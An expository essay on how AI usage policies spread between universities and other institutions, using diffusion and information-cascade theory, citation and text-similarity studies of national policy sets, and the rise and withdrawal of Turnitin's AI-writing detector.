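# How AI usage rules spread across institutions and carry technical errors along

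## Why organisations copy rules, and how copying can be shown

An AI usage rule is a policy, guideline, court order or ban that sets out who may use which AI systems, for what, and on what conditions. Universities have such rules for coursework, hospitals for diagnosis and patient records, courts for lawyers' filings, and government agencies for the software on employees' computers. Many of these rules date from the months after OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022, when institutions that had never needed a position on AI had to adopt one quickly.

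Few of these institutions employ anyone who builds AI systems. Their drafters often copy parts of other institutions' rules. Political scientists call it policy diffusion when one body's adoption of a rule changes the chance that others will adopt it. Copying saves work and can improve the result, since a small college can hardly test every chatbot. But most AI usage rules state or assume something about how the technology works, and a drafter who copies a rule also copies that claim or assumption, even if it is wrong.

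### Three pressures towards sameness

Sociologists use the word isomorphism for the tendency of organisations in the same field to grow alike in structure and rules. DiMaggio and Powell (1983) gave the standard account in *The Iron Cage Revisited*. They started from the paradox that once organisations form a recognisable field, their leaders make them more and more similar by trying to change them. They argued that the state and the professions had replaced market competition as the main cause of this similarity. The state and the professions exert three kinds of pressure. Coercive pressure comes from those with power over an organisation, such as a government or a funder. Mimetic pressure leads organisations to imitate others when they are unsure what to do. Normative pressure comes from the shared standards of a profession.

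One organisation can face all three pressures at once. Harrison (2024), in *Unlocking the “Iron Cage” of Corporate Conformity*, recounts how DiMaggio and Powell watched consultants at work in WNET, a public television station in New York. The Reagan administration had cut the government funding the station depended on, so its managers had good reason not to upset their critics in Washington. Broadcasting was also becoming a profession whose members took the same ideas of good management from employer to employer. The consultants, meanwhile, were spreading a small number of organisational models across the country. WNET had been a loose collection of autonomous departments, but on the consultants' advice it became more top-down and ended up looking like any other broadcaster.

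Coercive pressure is easiest to see in a direct order. On 29 September 2026 President Donald Trump signed the White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), an executive order requiring US federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" instead of "artificial intelligence" or "AI". It covers correspondence, websites, reports, policy documents and other non-statutory documents, according to the law firm Wiley (2026) in *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”*. Agencies need not change what they have already issued. The order did not change the law. It defines Super Intelligence by reference to the existing statutory definition of AI, which covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions towards goals that people have set, and so would seem to include a spam filter. Trump also gave his science adviser 60 days to draft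 a new legal definition, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*, but only Congress can enact one.

Giella (2026) found in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* that some ten weeks later officials were mostly complying, though unevenly. A State Department web page introduced one project as the department's "flagship effort on Super Intelligence" and then used "AI" four times. The Department of Energy announced awards for Super Intelligence in science, but half of the 12 projects it listed had "AI" in their descriptions. *The government stops saying AI* (Inside the Suits, 2026) points out that the order sets no date for the switch, so such pages may not breach it. Trump's instruction had no force outside the executive branch, where it met some defiance. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, ordered state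 agencies to keep the term "artificial intelligence", and Ted Lieu, a Democratic member of Congress, predicted that Congress would not adopt the new name for AI in general.

Agency web editors adopted this uniform wording because they were instructed to, not because they had studied the technology and concluded that the new name suited it. The name could mislead people who borrow from federal documents, because AI developers normally use "superintelligence" only for systems that surpass the best human minds in virtually every field. A county clerk who copies a paragraph about "SI" into a local policy may produce a rule that seems to cover only such systems and to exclude the chatbot the clerk uses. Wiley raises a related concern that federal terms will diverge from those in industry standards, state laws and companies' compliance programmes.

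Most institutions that write AI rules have no superior dictating the words, so uncertainty probably influences them more than power does. In *The Iron Cage Revisited*, DiMaggio and Powell expected imitation to be strongest where an organisation's goals are ambiguous and its technology is poorly understood. They argued that organisations in this position model themselves on others in their field that seem "more legitimate or successful". A dean who had to produce an AI policy within a single term in 2023 was unsure what a good policy would achieve or what the software could do, and knew that a more famous university had already published something. Normative pressure works more slowly, through the associations and training courses where librarians, lawyers or clinicians learn what their colleagues elsewhere regard as responsible practice. In real cases the pressures overlap, and the finished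 rule seldom shows which of them produced it.

### Rules that nobody follows

Meyer and Rowan (1977) argued in *Institutionalized Organizations* that an organisation may adopt a rule that does nothing for its work because the rule brings legitimacy. Having the accepted procedures makes an organisation look responsible and modern, and lets it defend itself against a charge of negligence, whether or not they improve its work. The procedures are also easy to assemble, from parts that Meyer and Rowan described as building blocks lying about the social landscape.

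A rule adopted for show can get in the way of the work. Following it makes the organisation less efficient, but dropping it damages the organisation's standing. Meyer and Rowan argued in 1977 that organisations deal with this conflict by decoupling, which means adopting a rule on paper while daily practice goes on unchanged. Managers inspect and coordinate less, and rely on "confidence and good faith" that people are doing their jobs properly. The paper was a theoretical argument that drew on other people's field studies, so researchers have to investigate how far practice departs from the rules in a given hospital or town hall.

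Decoupling helps a mistake in a rule go unnoticed. Staff who ignore the rule aren't harmed by the mistake, but they also produce no complaints or failed cases from which its drafters could learn of it. The text stays on the website for the next institution to find. A drafter there sees a policy in force at a respectable body and can't tell from the document that the people it was meant for stopped reading it long ago.

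### The routes a rule can take

In *The Mechanisms of Policy Diffusion* (2008), the political scientists Charles Shipan and Craig Volden studied four ways a policy can spread between governments, using the anti-smoking policies of the 675 largest US cities between 1975 and 2000. In learning, officials examine how a policy has worked elsewhere. In competition, they consider what they might lose to their neighbours. For example, a city council may hesitate to ban smoking in restaurants if diners can drive to the next town. In imitation, officials want their city to resemble another, whatever the policy has achieved there. In coercion, a higher level of government, here the state, pressures cities to act or limits what they can do. Shipan and Volden found evidence of all four. The effect of imitation was the shortest-lived, and larger cities were better at learning from others and less likely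 simply to imitate them.

Coercion and imitation correspond roughly to two of DiMaggio and Powell's pressures. Learning is the addition that matters here, because it is the only one of the four routes with a built-in check on truth. Unlike officials who imitate, those who look at results have some chance of noticing that a rule rests on a false belief. But a new technology has hardly any results to look at, so in the first year or two, much of what a committee sincerely calls learning from others must consist of reading their documents.

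### How careful bodies can all be wrong together

Imitation can be harmful even when each imitator has some evidence and weighs it sensibly. An information cascade is a run of decisions in which each body follows the earlier ones and disregards its own evidence. In *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*, Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992) proved that perfectly rational decision-makers will fall into such a cascade, and that it will often lead them to the wrong answer.

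In their simplest model, restated in terms of rules, universities decide one after another whether to adopt a rule. The rule is either good or bad, equally so for all of them, and the odds are even at the outset. Each university has one private piece of evidence, such as a small trial by its own staff, which is right with probability p, greater than one half. Each also sees what every earlier university decided, but not the evidence behind those decisions. A university that finds the odds exactly even tosses a coin.

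Let p be 0.7, and suppose the rule is bad. The first university has only its own trial to go on, so it adopts the rule 30% of the time. If it does, the second university also adopts the rule when its own trial is misleading (30%). When its trial is accurate (70%), that result and the first university's decision cancel out, so it tosses a coin, which adds another 35%. The chance that both adopt the bad rule is therefore 0.3 × 0.65, or 19.5%. By the same reasoning, both reject it 59.5% of the time, and they disagree the remaining 21%.

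If the third university has seen two adoptions, it will adopt the rule too, regardless of its own trial's result. Ohio State University's *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Exchange as Informational Cascades*, a set of lecture notes on the model, shows that a third university whose own trial went badly must still put the probability that the rule is good at (1+p)/3, which here is 57%. Because it would adopt either way, its adoption reveals nothing about its trial, so the fourth university and every one after it are in the same position as the third. If the first two disagreed, their evidence cancels out and the third decides as though it were first.

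Disagreements soon run out. After ten universities the chance that no cascade has begun is about 4 in 10,000. What decides the outcome is how often a pair agrees on the wrong answer compared with how often it agrees at all, and in general terms that gives

chance of a wrong cascade = (1−p)(2−p) / (2(1−p+p²)).

When each university's trial is right 70% of the time (p = 0.7), the chance of a wrong cascade is 24.7%. A university deciding alone would be wrong 30% of the time, so a sequence of twenty or even two thousand universities does only about five percentage points better. The chance of a wrong cascade rises to 37% if each trial is right 60% of the time, and is still 6% if each is right 90% of the time.

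Compare a vote. If 101 universities each judged the rule on their own trial alone, with p still at 0.7, and the majority decided, the majority would be wrong about 1.3 times in 100,000. The universities in the vote are no cleverer than those in the procession. The vote simply counts all 101 trials, whereas in the cascade everything after the first few goes to waste. (The trials do have to be independent. If all 101 committees had formed their view from the same newspaper article, the vote would be worth little more than the article.)

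A well-informed leader can make things worse, and the lecture notes give this as a general result. Suppose the first university's evidence is right 71% of the time and everyone else's 70%. If the second university's evidence conflicts with the leader's, it no longer has a reason to toss a coin. It follows the leader, whose evidence is slightly better, and so does every university after it. They are all wrong whenever the leader is, which is 29% of the time and more often than when no university had an edge. This is a concern for a field in which everyone looks to the same two or three famous institutions.

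If the universities in the model had published their trials as well as their decisions, contrary findings would have accumulated and eventually changed people's minds, as Bikhchandani and colleagues point out. A cascade also breaks easily because it rests on little evidence. One new piece of public evidence, even if it is slightly less reliable than the trials, can be enough to make a university stop following the others if its own trial went against the rule. If such evidence keeps arriving, the universities eventually settle on the right answer.

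Cascades can also break for poor reasons. In one example from the same lecture notes, evidence is right 90% of the time, and the correct answer has a 5% chance of changing after a hundred decisions. The bodies deciding in turn reverse their behaviour more than 9% of the time, nearly twice as often as the correct answer changes, only because they have become a little less sure.

Real institutions fit this model loosely, because they can revise their decisions, their needs differ, and their policies usually give at least some reasons. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021), a later review of the theory, acknowledges that watching others can pool information efficiently as well as block learning altogether. The 1992 paper also lists other causes of conformity: sanctions against those who deviate, practical benefits from doing what everyone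 else does, and a preference for fitting in. Small shocks do not break these kinds of conformity.

This difference should affect whether institutions fix mistakes in their AI rules. If they inferred a false belief from one another's decisions, one credible public correction should do much to dispel it. But if they keep a mistaken rule because a regulator expects it, or because dropping it would look negligent, they may all know about the correction and still leave the text unchanged.

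### What counts as a technical error

A technical error is a statement or assumption in a rule that is wrong about how the AI systems it covers work. Some of these were already false when written. For example, a college might have told its teachers in 2023 that chatbots copy their answers from stored web pages, so a web search for any sentence would find its source. Chatbots generate their sentences piece by piece, so the search would usually have found nothing.

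Other statements were once true. A library guide from December 2022 might warn that ChatGPT cannot look anything up on the web, which was correct then but stopped being true within a year. Some statements are true, but about a different kind of system. Generative AI, meaning AI that produces text, images, code or other content, sometimes makes up facts. If a town council copies a warning about this into its rule for a program that only ranks applications for parking permits, its clerks will watch for an error the program does not make, without having been warned that it might rank one neighbourhood unfairly low.

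These mistakes call for different precautions. A competent reader would have caught the college's mistake on the day it was drafted. The library's guide was not yet wrong when it was drafted, so somebody has to reread it later. The council's warning would pass a fact-check, since generative AI does make things up, so it is more useful to check which software the warning is about.

A rule can be sensible even if the reason given for it is false. Suppose a clinic forbids staff to paste patients' names into a public chatbot "because it will show them to other users". Chatbots don't ordinarily work that way, but the ban is still sensible because the company that runs the chatbot may keep whatever staff type into it. A true reason can also lead to a harmful rule. An employer might correctly observe that chatbots make things up, ban all AI software as a result, and so deprive a deaf employee of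 the automatic captions she relies on in meetings. Whether a rule does harm is therefore a separate question from whether its stated reason is true, and answering it takes evidence about the people affected. False reasons do usually cause some problems, though. Staff who recognise that the reason is false may stop taking the rule seriously, and a later drafter who believes it may extend the rule to cases where it does hurt someone.

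### Telling a copy from a coincidence

Drafters seldom say what they copied, so researchers have to infer it from evidence, most obviously matching text. Two people writing independently will often use the same short phrase, particularly in official prose, but a long run of identical words is hard to explain by chance, especially if the words are unusual. Researchers first have to exclude stock phrases such as "responsible and ethical use", because otherwise all the policies that contain them would look like copies of each other.

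Citations are more direct evidence, because they show that the drafters knew of another document. Researchers can also map them, as in the citation network of German universities' AI policies. But citations don't show how much the drafters took from the document they cite, and a drafter who copied a whole page may cite nobody. Dates help establish the direction of copying, since a text cannot derive from one that did not yet exist. However, a draft may circulate for months before publication. Institutions also often overwrite old versions of a web page, so archived copies are safer evidence than the date at the foot of the current one.

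The strongest evidence of copying is a shared error, a distinctive mistake or odd wording that appears in two documents. The method comes from scholars who edit ancient works. They usually have only copies of copies, and in the nineteenth century they learned to sort these into families by their mistakes. Correct readings help little, because any two faithful copies will agree on them. But if two manuscripts leave out the same line, or garble a name in the same peculiar way, one scribe probably copied the other, or both copied a third manuscript that already had the error. The German philologist Paul Maas later specified that the error must be one that two scribes were very unlikely to make independently.

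Publishers have also planted errors on purpose to detect copying. Rural Telephone Service, a small company in Kansas, put fictitious entries in its telephone directory. Four of them appeared in a directory from a rival publisher, Feist, which left little doubt that Feist had copied from Rural. In 1991 the US Supreme Court ruled that Feist had been free to take the listings.

Maas's condition is hard to meet for AI rules, because many false beliefs about AI are widespread and two committees can pick up the same one from the news without either having seen the other's policy. A shared false belief therefore doesn't prove copying, but it is good evidence when both policies state it in the same unusual words, with the same wrong date or the same dead link. Policies that share no errors may still have been copied, since an attentive copyist corrects the mistakes he notices. Policy drafters, like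 some medieval scribes, also often work from several sources at once, so their policies may not form a simple family tree.

Without traces of this kind, similar rules are weak evidence of copying. Two hospitals under the same privacy law will forbid the same disclosures. US court orders on AI in legal filings share a good deal of wording, but they also concern the same duty of lawyers to stand behind what they file. The State Department and the Department of Energy both began writing "Super Intelligence" in the autumn of 2026 on instructions from the White House, so neither had to copy the other.

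Even the pattern of adoption over time may not show whether governments copied one another. In *A Formal Model of Learning and Policy Diffusion* (2008), Craig Volden, Michael Ting and Daniel Carpenter compared governments that learn from one another with governments that learn only from their own experience, and found that both can produce much the same pattern. They concluded that much of what scholars had accepted as evidence of diffusion could have come from governments acting alone. Showing that institutions copied a rule therefore requires comparing how alike their documents are with how alike they would be if the writers had faced the same law and the same problem but never read each other's work.

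## University AI policies: who cites whom

Universities are convenient for studying copying because many publish their AI policies and link to the documents their drafters consulted. Graceva, Goerke and Breiter (2025), in *Organisation Hochschule unter Druck*, followed those links in German policies to see whether DiMaggio and Powell's three pressures were making the policies alike.

The researchers made two random draws in each of Germany's 16 federal states, each time picking one university, one university of applied sciences and one college of art or music. The sample came to 88 institutions rather than 96 because some states have no art or music college, or only one university. The researchers then looked for official documents that gave an institution's members concrete rules on AI, excluding those that only listed tools or referred readers elsewhere. They found 29 and used all of them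 for the citation analysis. For a closer reading, they dropped the policies that came from a single department or applied to a single faculty, and two researchers independently coded the remaining 20.

### How the scoring works

The citation analysis covered links to other universities and also to outside organisations, laws and software. To find the most influential items in this network, Graceva and colleagues used HITS (Hypertext-Induced Topic Selection), an algorithm that the computer scientist Jon Kleinberg published in 1999. HITS gives every item two scores. An item is a good "authority" if good hubs link to it, and a good "hub" if it links to good authorities. Since each definition depends on the other, a computer has to work the scores out in rounds:

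1. Give every item a hub score of 1.
2. Set each item's authority score to the sum of the hub scores of the items that link to it.
3. Set each item's hub score to the sum of the authority scores of the items it links to.
4. Scale both sets of scores down so that they don't grow without limit, then repeat steps 2 and 3 until they settle.

Suppose there are four policies. One links to ChatGPT and college X, two link only to ChatGPT, and the last links only to college Y. In the first round, ChatGPT gets an authority score of 3 and the two colleges get 1 each. The policy that cites X also cites ChatGPT, so its hub score rises to 4, while the policy that cites Y stays at 1. Without scaling, the second round gives ChatGPT 10, X 4 and Y 1, and the third gives them 34, 14 and 1. With scaling, Y's score shrinks towards zero, even though X and Y have one citation each.

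A HITS score depends on both the number of citations and what else the citing policies cite, so it is not a citation count, although Graceva and colleagues loosely describe it as one. It is also not a share of the total, since the four highest authority scores in the German network add up to more than 1.

### What the German network shows

ChatGPT had the highest authority score, at 0.55. The Heidelberg University of Education, a teacher-training institution, scored 0.29. The Hochschulforum Digitalisierung, a national forum on digital change in higher education, scored 0.27, and the AI search engine Perplexity scored 0.25. The next university ranked thirteenth, with a score of 0.11.

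Heidelberg published one of the first German policies, and Graceva and colleagues suggest that others turned to it because it had acted early or because they thought it had expertise. This looks like imitation under uncertainty. The institution being copied need not be the richest or most famous in the field, since a drafter in a hurry may use whatever a credible body has already put online.

However, ChatGPT ranked first even though no university would model its policy on a chatbot, so a citation is weak evidence of influence. Drafters linked to ChatGPT as a tool their readers might use, and a link to Heidelberg may likewise be only a suggestion for further reading. The network's international reach calls for the same caution. Of its 169 actors, 105 were German, 32 were American, and the rest were in eleven other countries. The American total probably includes software such as ChatGPT and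 Perplexity, as well as universities that a German drafter might imitate.

The researchers also compared texts systematically and counted overlapping passages as connections, so the network could capture some copying that the drafters did not acknowledge. But an overlap alone doesn't show who copied whom. The researchers give no figures for how much text the policies share, and no estimate of how alike the policies would be anyway under the same European data-protection and AI laws, so readers can't use the network to tell copying from independent drafting.

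The evidence that particular texts spread is stronger. The University of Trier hosts a copy of Spannagel's *Rules for Tools* (2023), in which a Heidelberg professor allows students in his own course to use any tool, including ChatGPT, and makes them responsible for the results. Graceva and colleagues name Heidelberg without identifying the documents that other institutions cited, so some of Heidelberg's authority could come from one professor's course rules. The Austrian college PHK openly bases some of its recommendations on a 2023 guide by Gimpel and colleagues. In the English-speaking world, Lance Eaton's *Syllabi Policies for AI Generative Tools* is a shared online document that collects teachers' course policies to help other teachers write theirs. These cases show routes by which a sentence could spread, but not how many drafters used them.

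### The claim that every policy made

All 20 policies that Graceva and colleagues read closely included the claim that no technical method can currently detect AI-written text reliably. The drafters recommended other checks, such as common sense, compulsory statements of sources, and unannounced follow-up questions in online oral exams. They still treated unauthorised use of AI in an exam as cheating, which staff must report to the examination board even when it is hard to prove.

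The agreement among all 20 institutions is striking, but it doesn't prove copying. The claim was defensible when the policies were drafted, and competent people working separately would tend to agree on it. Copying it later is risky because it includes the words "at present". A drafter who copies the sentence from a 2023 policy in 2025 applies it to 2025 without testing whether it still holds. If detection had improved in the meantime, the new policy would be wrong when adopted, and its apparent agreement with the other 19 would reassure anyone who checked. A visible date helps a little. The *Handreichung „Einsatz von KI-basierten Werkzeugen in Studium und Lehre“* (2025) from htw saar, one of the 20 institutions, has "as of 23 July 2025" beside the page number, so a borrower can see how old the text is.

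Filipova and Skliarova (2026), in *From Permissive Practices to Institutional Norms*, searched the websites of 97 leading Russian universities and found documents regulating AI in education at only ten. Two of the ten, a power-engineering university in Moscow and a technological university in Kazan, check final theses for AI-written text with a commercial system called Antiplagiat. A student whose thesis is flagged may revise it, but faces expulsion if a second check still finds AI-written text.

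The German statement and the Russian procedure can't both be right about detection unless the software works far better in Russian. The contrast shows that institutions in one country can settle on an assumption that institutions elsewhere reject. The next section discusses whether detectors work. The two Russian procedures are almost identical. One university may have copied the other, but both procedures regulate the use of the same product, and its report alone could have led two committees to the same steps.

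### Borrowed phrases and missing procedures

Filipova and Skliarova describe Russian policy-making as a mixture of borrowed formulas and an "institutional vacuum" where the procedures should be. Only three of the ten universities set out ethical principles for AI. Two others drew on a national code of AI ethics but did not spell out its principles in their own documents, which the researchers interpret as ceremonial adoption. St Petersburg State University recommends that AI-generated material make up no more than 20% of a student's work but gives no consequence for exceeding this. A medical university in Ryazan sets a 5% limit for teaching materials, also without a sanction. Such limits rest on the technical assumption that somebody can measure the AI share of a text.

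Filipova and Skliarova found no direct evidence that drafters had knowingly reproduced the wording of leading universities' documents. They conclude that Russian universities borrow the genre, meaning the general structure and rhetoric of an AI policy, more than its specific content. Ten documents, coded by one person, are a small base for a conclusion about a whole country, but the distinction is useful because a committee can know how AI policies usually sound without consulting a particular one.

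In *What UK university AI policies actually do*, Illingworth (2026) found a similar gap between phrases and procedures. On one day in February 2026, he searched for the policies of 163 institutions with degree-awarding powers and found 96 that were publicly available. In each, he counted words from two lists, one of 34 terms about detection and punishment, such as "misconduct" and "penalty", and one of 43 terms about education, such as "critical thinking" and "literacy". His "framing ratio" is the number of detection words divided by the number of words from both lists, so it runs from 0 for purely educational language to 1 for purely punitive language. The average was 0.215, and by this measure 83 of the 96 policies were mainly educational.

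Illingworth then read 19 of the policies in full and judged the computer's label misleading for 12. The computer had classed Loughborough University's policy as educational, with a ratio of 0.364, but the core of the policy is a four-step procedure in which students save the AI's outputs, acknowledge the tool, describe how they used it and reference it. Illingworth calls this an audit trail for possible misconduct cases. Someone else might call it ordinary scholarly practice, and he was the only person who coded the policies. He also chose the 19 to cover a wide range of approaches, so 12 out of 19 isn't an estimate for British universities as a whole. That doesn't affect his main point, which is that counting the words drafters used can't show what a policy requires of students.

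He also found that policies copied assumptions from the university's own older rules, which citation maps do not show. Seven of the 19 policies were mainly part of an academic misconduct framework, and he judged six of those seven to be oriented towards detection. In every case he examined, the framework was older than the AI guidance. The drafters had added AI to rules written for plagiarism, where an investigator can often compare the student's essay with the copied source, but with a chatbot there is usually no such source to find.

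### How close is a school to its own university?

Manikonda and Outlaw (2026), in *Policy Fragmentation or Institutional Alignment?*, measured likeness inside institutions directly. They collected AI policies from 130 American research universities and found only eight whose business schools had a policy of their own. A language model turned each policy into a long list of numbers that represents its meaning. The researchers then compared each school's list, a, with its university's list, b, using a standard measure called cosine similarity:

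similarity = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

The score is 1 if the two lists point in exactly the same direction and close to 0 if they have nothing in common. The eight pairs averaged 0.767, ranging from 0.59 to 0.99. Manikonda and Outlaw conclude that the school's policy differed from the university's everywhere except at Berkeley and Northwestern. The schools wrote more about teaching, and the universities wrote more about data security and purchasing.

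On this kind of similarity measure, any two documents about AI at universities will score well above zero because they share a subject, and two sentences can rate as close even if one permits what the other forbids. An average of 0.767 therefore does not mean that 77% of the text is the same. The study lacks a baseline, such as the similarity between Wharton's policy and that of an unconnected university. Comparing the eight business schools with each other would also help. If they resembled one another more than they resembled their own universities, that would point to copying within the profession, or at least to shared professional habits. As it stands, the study provides little evidence on whether universities copy from other universities.

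### What happens after adoption

Illingworth compared a policy's language with the procedure on the same page. Decoupling in Meyer and Rowan's sense is a gap between written policy and daily practice, and researchers can find it only by asking the people involved. In a survey of computing instructors reported in *Barriers that Programming Instructors Face While Performing Emergency Pedagogical Design* (2025), only 26% said that institutional constraints or policies had helped them integrate generative AI into their teaching. None of the instructors interviewed had a course policy that distinguished standalone chatbots from AI built into code editors or web search. A student trying to obey a ban on "using AI" may therefore not know whether an ordinary web search breaks it.

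*Generative AI in Higher Education* (2025), a study of students at an American liberal arts college, suggests that better guidance could prevent such unintentional violations. It also cites a survey designed to make students less reluctant to admit undeclared AI use, which estimated that 16% had used it in an exam or assignment. *The AI Adaptation Gap in Higher Education* (2026) suggests that rules may have little effect if people see no practical value in them, though its data come from a single point in time and can't establish cause. These findings make decoupling likely in universities, but measuring it would require following one university's rule into its classrooms and examination boards.

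Chan (2026), in *How Colleges and Universities are Adopting AI in Higher Education*, checked the websites of the world's 100 top-ranked universities for 20 signs of AI adoption. He found AI-powered campus services at 93 of them, but found no policy at any of them requiring AI tools to be accessible to disabled students. He acknowledges that some may cover this in their general disability rules. A university's rank had almost no correlation with its overall adoption score (about 0.04). This is some evidence that AI adoption doesn't simply follow prestige, but all the universities in the sample are prestigious, so the study hardly tests whether small colleges imitate them.

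### Variety or convergence?

The strongest evidence of convergence comes from the United States. LaFrance's *Governing Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026) examined roughly 400 documents and web pages from the 50 flagship public universities, one in each state. All 50 left decisions about students' use of AI to the individual course, and 44 gave instructors sample wording for the syllabus. Many warned against relying on a detector alone in misconduct cases. But American professors had authority over their own courses long before ChatGPT, and LaFrance argues that the universities' responses reinforce this division of power. The universities could therefore have arrived at similar policies without copying one another.

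Other surveys found more variety. *Mapping the Authorized Boundary* (2026) summarises a survey of 343 universities in five countries, in which instructors commonly had discretion but the reasons and the level of detail differed by region. The policies examined in *Navigating the Ethical and Societal Impacts of Generative AI* (2025) all combined appeals to virtue, advice on use and demands for compliance, in differing proportions. A table in *From Policing Provenance to Designing for Evidence* (2026) has three entries for Oxford: one leaves the decision to staff, one prohibits AI and one permits it within limits. The same table classes United Arab Emirates University as requiring or using AI detectors and Arts University Bournemouth as avoiding or banning them, while a Stanford policy treats detector results only as an indicator.

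Much of the disagreement comes from what the researchers chose to compare. Universities look alike in the topics their policies cover and in who makes the decisions, but they differ in tone, penalties and what they permit. LaFrance's sample fits both descriptions, since he classed 32 of the flagships as balanced, 10 as keen on innovation and 8 as restrictive. Illingworth infers from the variety in Britain that each university seems to be drafting "in isolation", partly because so many policies are hard to find. But some of the British policies refer to principles that the Russell Group, an association of research universities, published in 2023, and policies with different penalties can still share sentences.

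Shared wording matters more than penalties for the spread of technical errors. A university has to fit its sanctions to its own examination rules and national law, but it can copy a statement about what detectors can do word for word. Policies can therefore differ greatly in what they require and still repeat the same claim about the technology. None of these studies reports a shared error that would prove such copying. However, Illingworth has put the full text of all 96 British policies in a public repository, where anyone can search them for repeated odd phrases or dead links.

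## AI-writing detectors in universities

While German universities were writing that no technical method could reliably detect AI-written text, many universities elsewhere already had software that was supposed to do so. The best-known product comes from Turnitin, an American company whose plagiarism checker compares students' work with an archive of existing text and highlights the matches. In April 2023 Turnitin added a detector that estimates how much of a paper AI wrote. The company claimed a false-positive rate of 1%, meaning that the detector would mistake 1% of human-written papers for AI writing.

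### Switched on, then off

Turnitin gave its customers the detector without asking them. Vanderbilt University complained that it got less than a day's notice, couldn't turn the feature off and had no insight into how it worked. In its first six weeks the detector processed 38 million submissions, according to THE Journal's *Turnitin AI Detector Analyzed 38M Submissions in its First 6 Weeks* (2023). Turnitin's chief product officer, Annie Chechitelli, acknowledged at the time that teachers were unsure what they could do when it flagged something.

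Vanderbilt disabled Turnitin's AI detector on 16 August 2023. It was worried about false accusations and about reports that detectors mistook non-native speakers' English for AI writing. It was also concerned that Turnitin had not disclosed which patterns its software looked for. Vanderbilt had submitted 75,000 papers to Turnitin in 2022, and it calculated that, with a 1% error rate, the detector could have wrongly flagged about 750 of them. This is a fair estimate because ChatGPT only appeared at the end of November 2022, so students had written nearly all of those papers themselves.

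Vanderbilt mentioned several months of testing but gave no results. Other universities could see its decision but not the evidence behind it, which is how an information cascade starts. Four weeks later, Oregon State University switched its detector off too. Its announcement, *Turnitin AI Detection Disabled* (2023), lists three of Vanderbilt's reasons (false positives, non-native speakers and undisclosed methods) and shares a seven-word phrase with Vanderbilt's announcement, "After several months of using and testing". Oregon State may have borrowed the phrase, but two IT offices describing a trial of the same product could also have written it independently, and the texts share no distinctive mistake that would settle the question. Baylor University openly acknowledged other universities' decisions when it let the feature lapse in December 2023. *Turnitin AI Expiration* describes Baylor's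 decision as consistent with those of many "comparator institutions".

Some universities dropped the detector for other reasons. San Francisco State lost it in June 2024 because Turnitin had started to charge extra (*Discontinuation of TurnItIn AI detection tool availability*). The University of Cape Town stopped using detectors in October 2025 under a new framework that puts AI literacy and assessment design ahead of automated surveillance (Nozulela, 2025, *UCT discontinues AI detection tools, including Turnitin’s AI Score*). Curtin University in Perth followed on 1 January 2026. Curtin spoke of trust, clarity and better assessments in its announcement, *Update on Turnitin AI-Detection Tool* (2025), but told its teachers more bluntly in a guide that AI use "cannot be reliably detected or prohibited in unsupervised settings".

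Other universities do offer Turnitin's AI detector. Fresno State's *Turnitin AI Writing Detection Pilot* began in the summer of 2025, when many others had already dropped it. Temple University gives teachers access after they complete a short training course, according to its help page, *Turnitin AI Detector*.

### How a detector reaches its score

A language model writes by repeatedly picking a likely next word, so its text tends to be more predictable than a person's. Turnitin trains its software on examples of both kinds of writing until it can tell them apart. The software then handles a paper in four steps:

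1. It discards whatever is not continuous prose, such as lists, tables and references. An English paper needs at least 300 words of prose.
2. It gives each remaining sentence a score between 0 and 1, taking the surrounding text into account.
3. It labels a sentence as AI if the score is above a set threshold.
4. It reports the percentage of sentences with that label. If the result is between 1% and 19%, the instructor sees an asterisk instead of a number, because false positives are more common there.

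A result of 40% therefore means that the software attributes 40% of the sentences to AI, not that there is a 40% chance that the student cheated. The two are easy to confuse. For example, Idaho Pressbooks' *AI Detection and Accountability*, a chapter of a guide for college teachers, describes detector results as "probability scores".

The error rates are just as easy to confuse. In June 2023 Chechitelli put the rate at under 1% for whole documents and about 4% for single sentences, according to *University removes AI detection feature from Turnitin* in the student newspaper The Hawk. The document rate counts only papers that score 20% or more. Someone who quotes the 4% without saying that it applies to sentences makes the risk to a student look about four times as high.

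Other detectors differ in method. GPTZero measures how surprising the word choices are and how much that varies through a text, while Pangram and Originality.ai, like Turnitin, learn from labelled examples. But every detector has to draw a line somewhere. In *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (2025), Jabarian and Imas call a text's score s and the threshold τ, and define the two possible errors as

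false-positive rate = Pr(s ≥ τ, given that a person wrote the text)

false-negative rate = Pr(s < τ, given that AI wrote the text).

Raising the detection threshold τ reduces false accusations against students but lets more AI writing through. Turnitin says it has chosen to miss some AI text to limit false accusations, so a paper it scores at 50% could be as much as 65% AI-written.

### Washington State and its six peers

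Washington State University cancelled its AI-writing detector in February 2026. In *Cancellation of Turnitin AI Detection software and the Use of AI Detectors*, a memo explaining the decision to instructors, vice provost Bill Davis (2026) began by saying that it brought the university into line with other leading research universities "who have banned its use in academic integrity". He named six: Berkeley, Colorado State, Indiana, Michigan State, Oregon State and the University of Washington.

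Most of them had done something milder. Colorado State never switched the detector on. In *Why you can't find Turnitin's AI Writing Detection tool*, the director of its academic integrity programme described "a pause for the rollout" that the university and other members of the Unizin consortium had requested. A faculty group was then to study the tool and recommend whether to adopt it. Berkeley ran a pilot from autumn 2023 to spring 2025 in which instructors could choose to use the detector (McChrystal, 2025, *What We Learned From the AI Detection Pilot at UC Berkeley*). It reportedly opted out afterwards. Oregon State disabled the feature. Michigan State University's *Turnitin AI Detection* describes it only as "not currently available".

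Indiana University comes closest to a ban. Its *Generative AI in the Classroom FAQs* states that the university has approved no detector and that such tools are unreliable. The University of Washington's letter to all students, summarised in the unofficial *UW AI Policy Directory*, covers when AI use counts as cheating but leaves open whether an instructor may use a detector to look for it.

Davis was broadly right that his peers were doing without Turnitin's detector, but "banned" is too strong for most of them. A university can decline to provide the detector without forbidding professors to bring its results to a hearing. A university that pauses its use for study has not yet judged it, so the pause isn't evidence that the detector is bad. Counting the pause as a ban makes it look as if the university examined the detector and rejected it.

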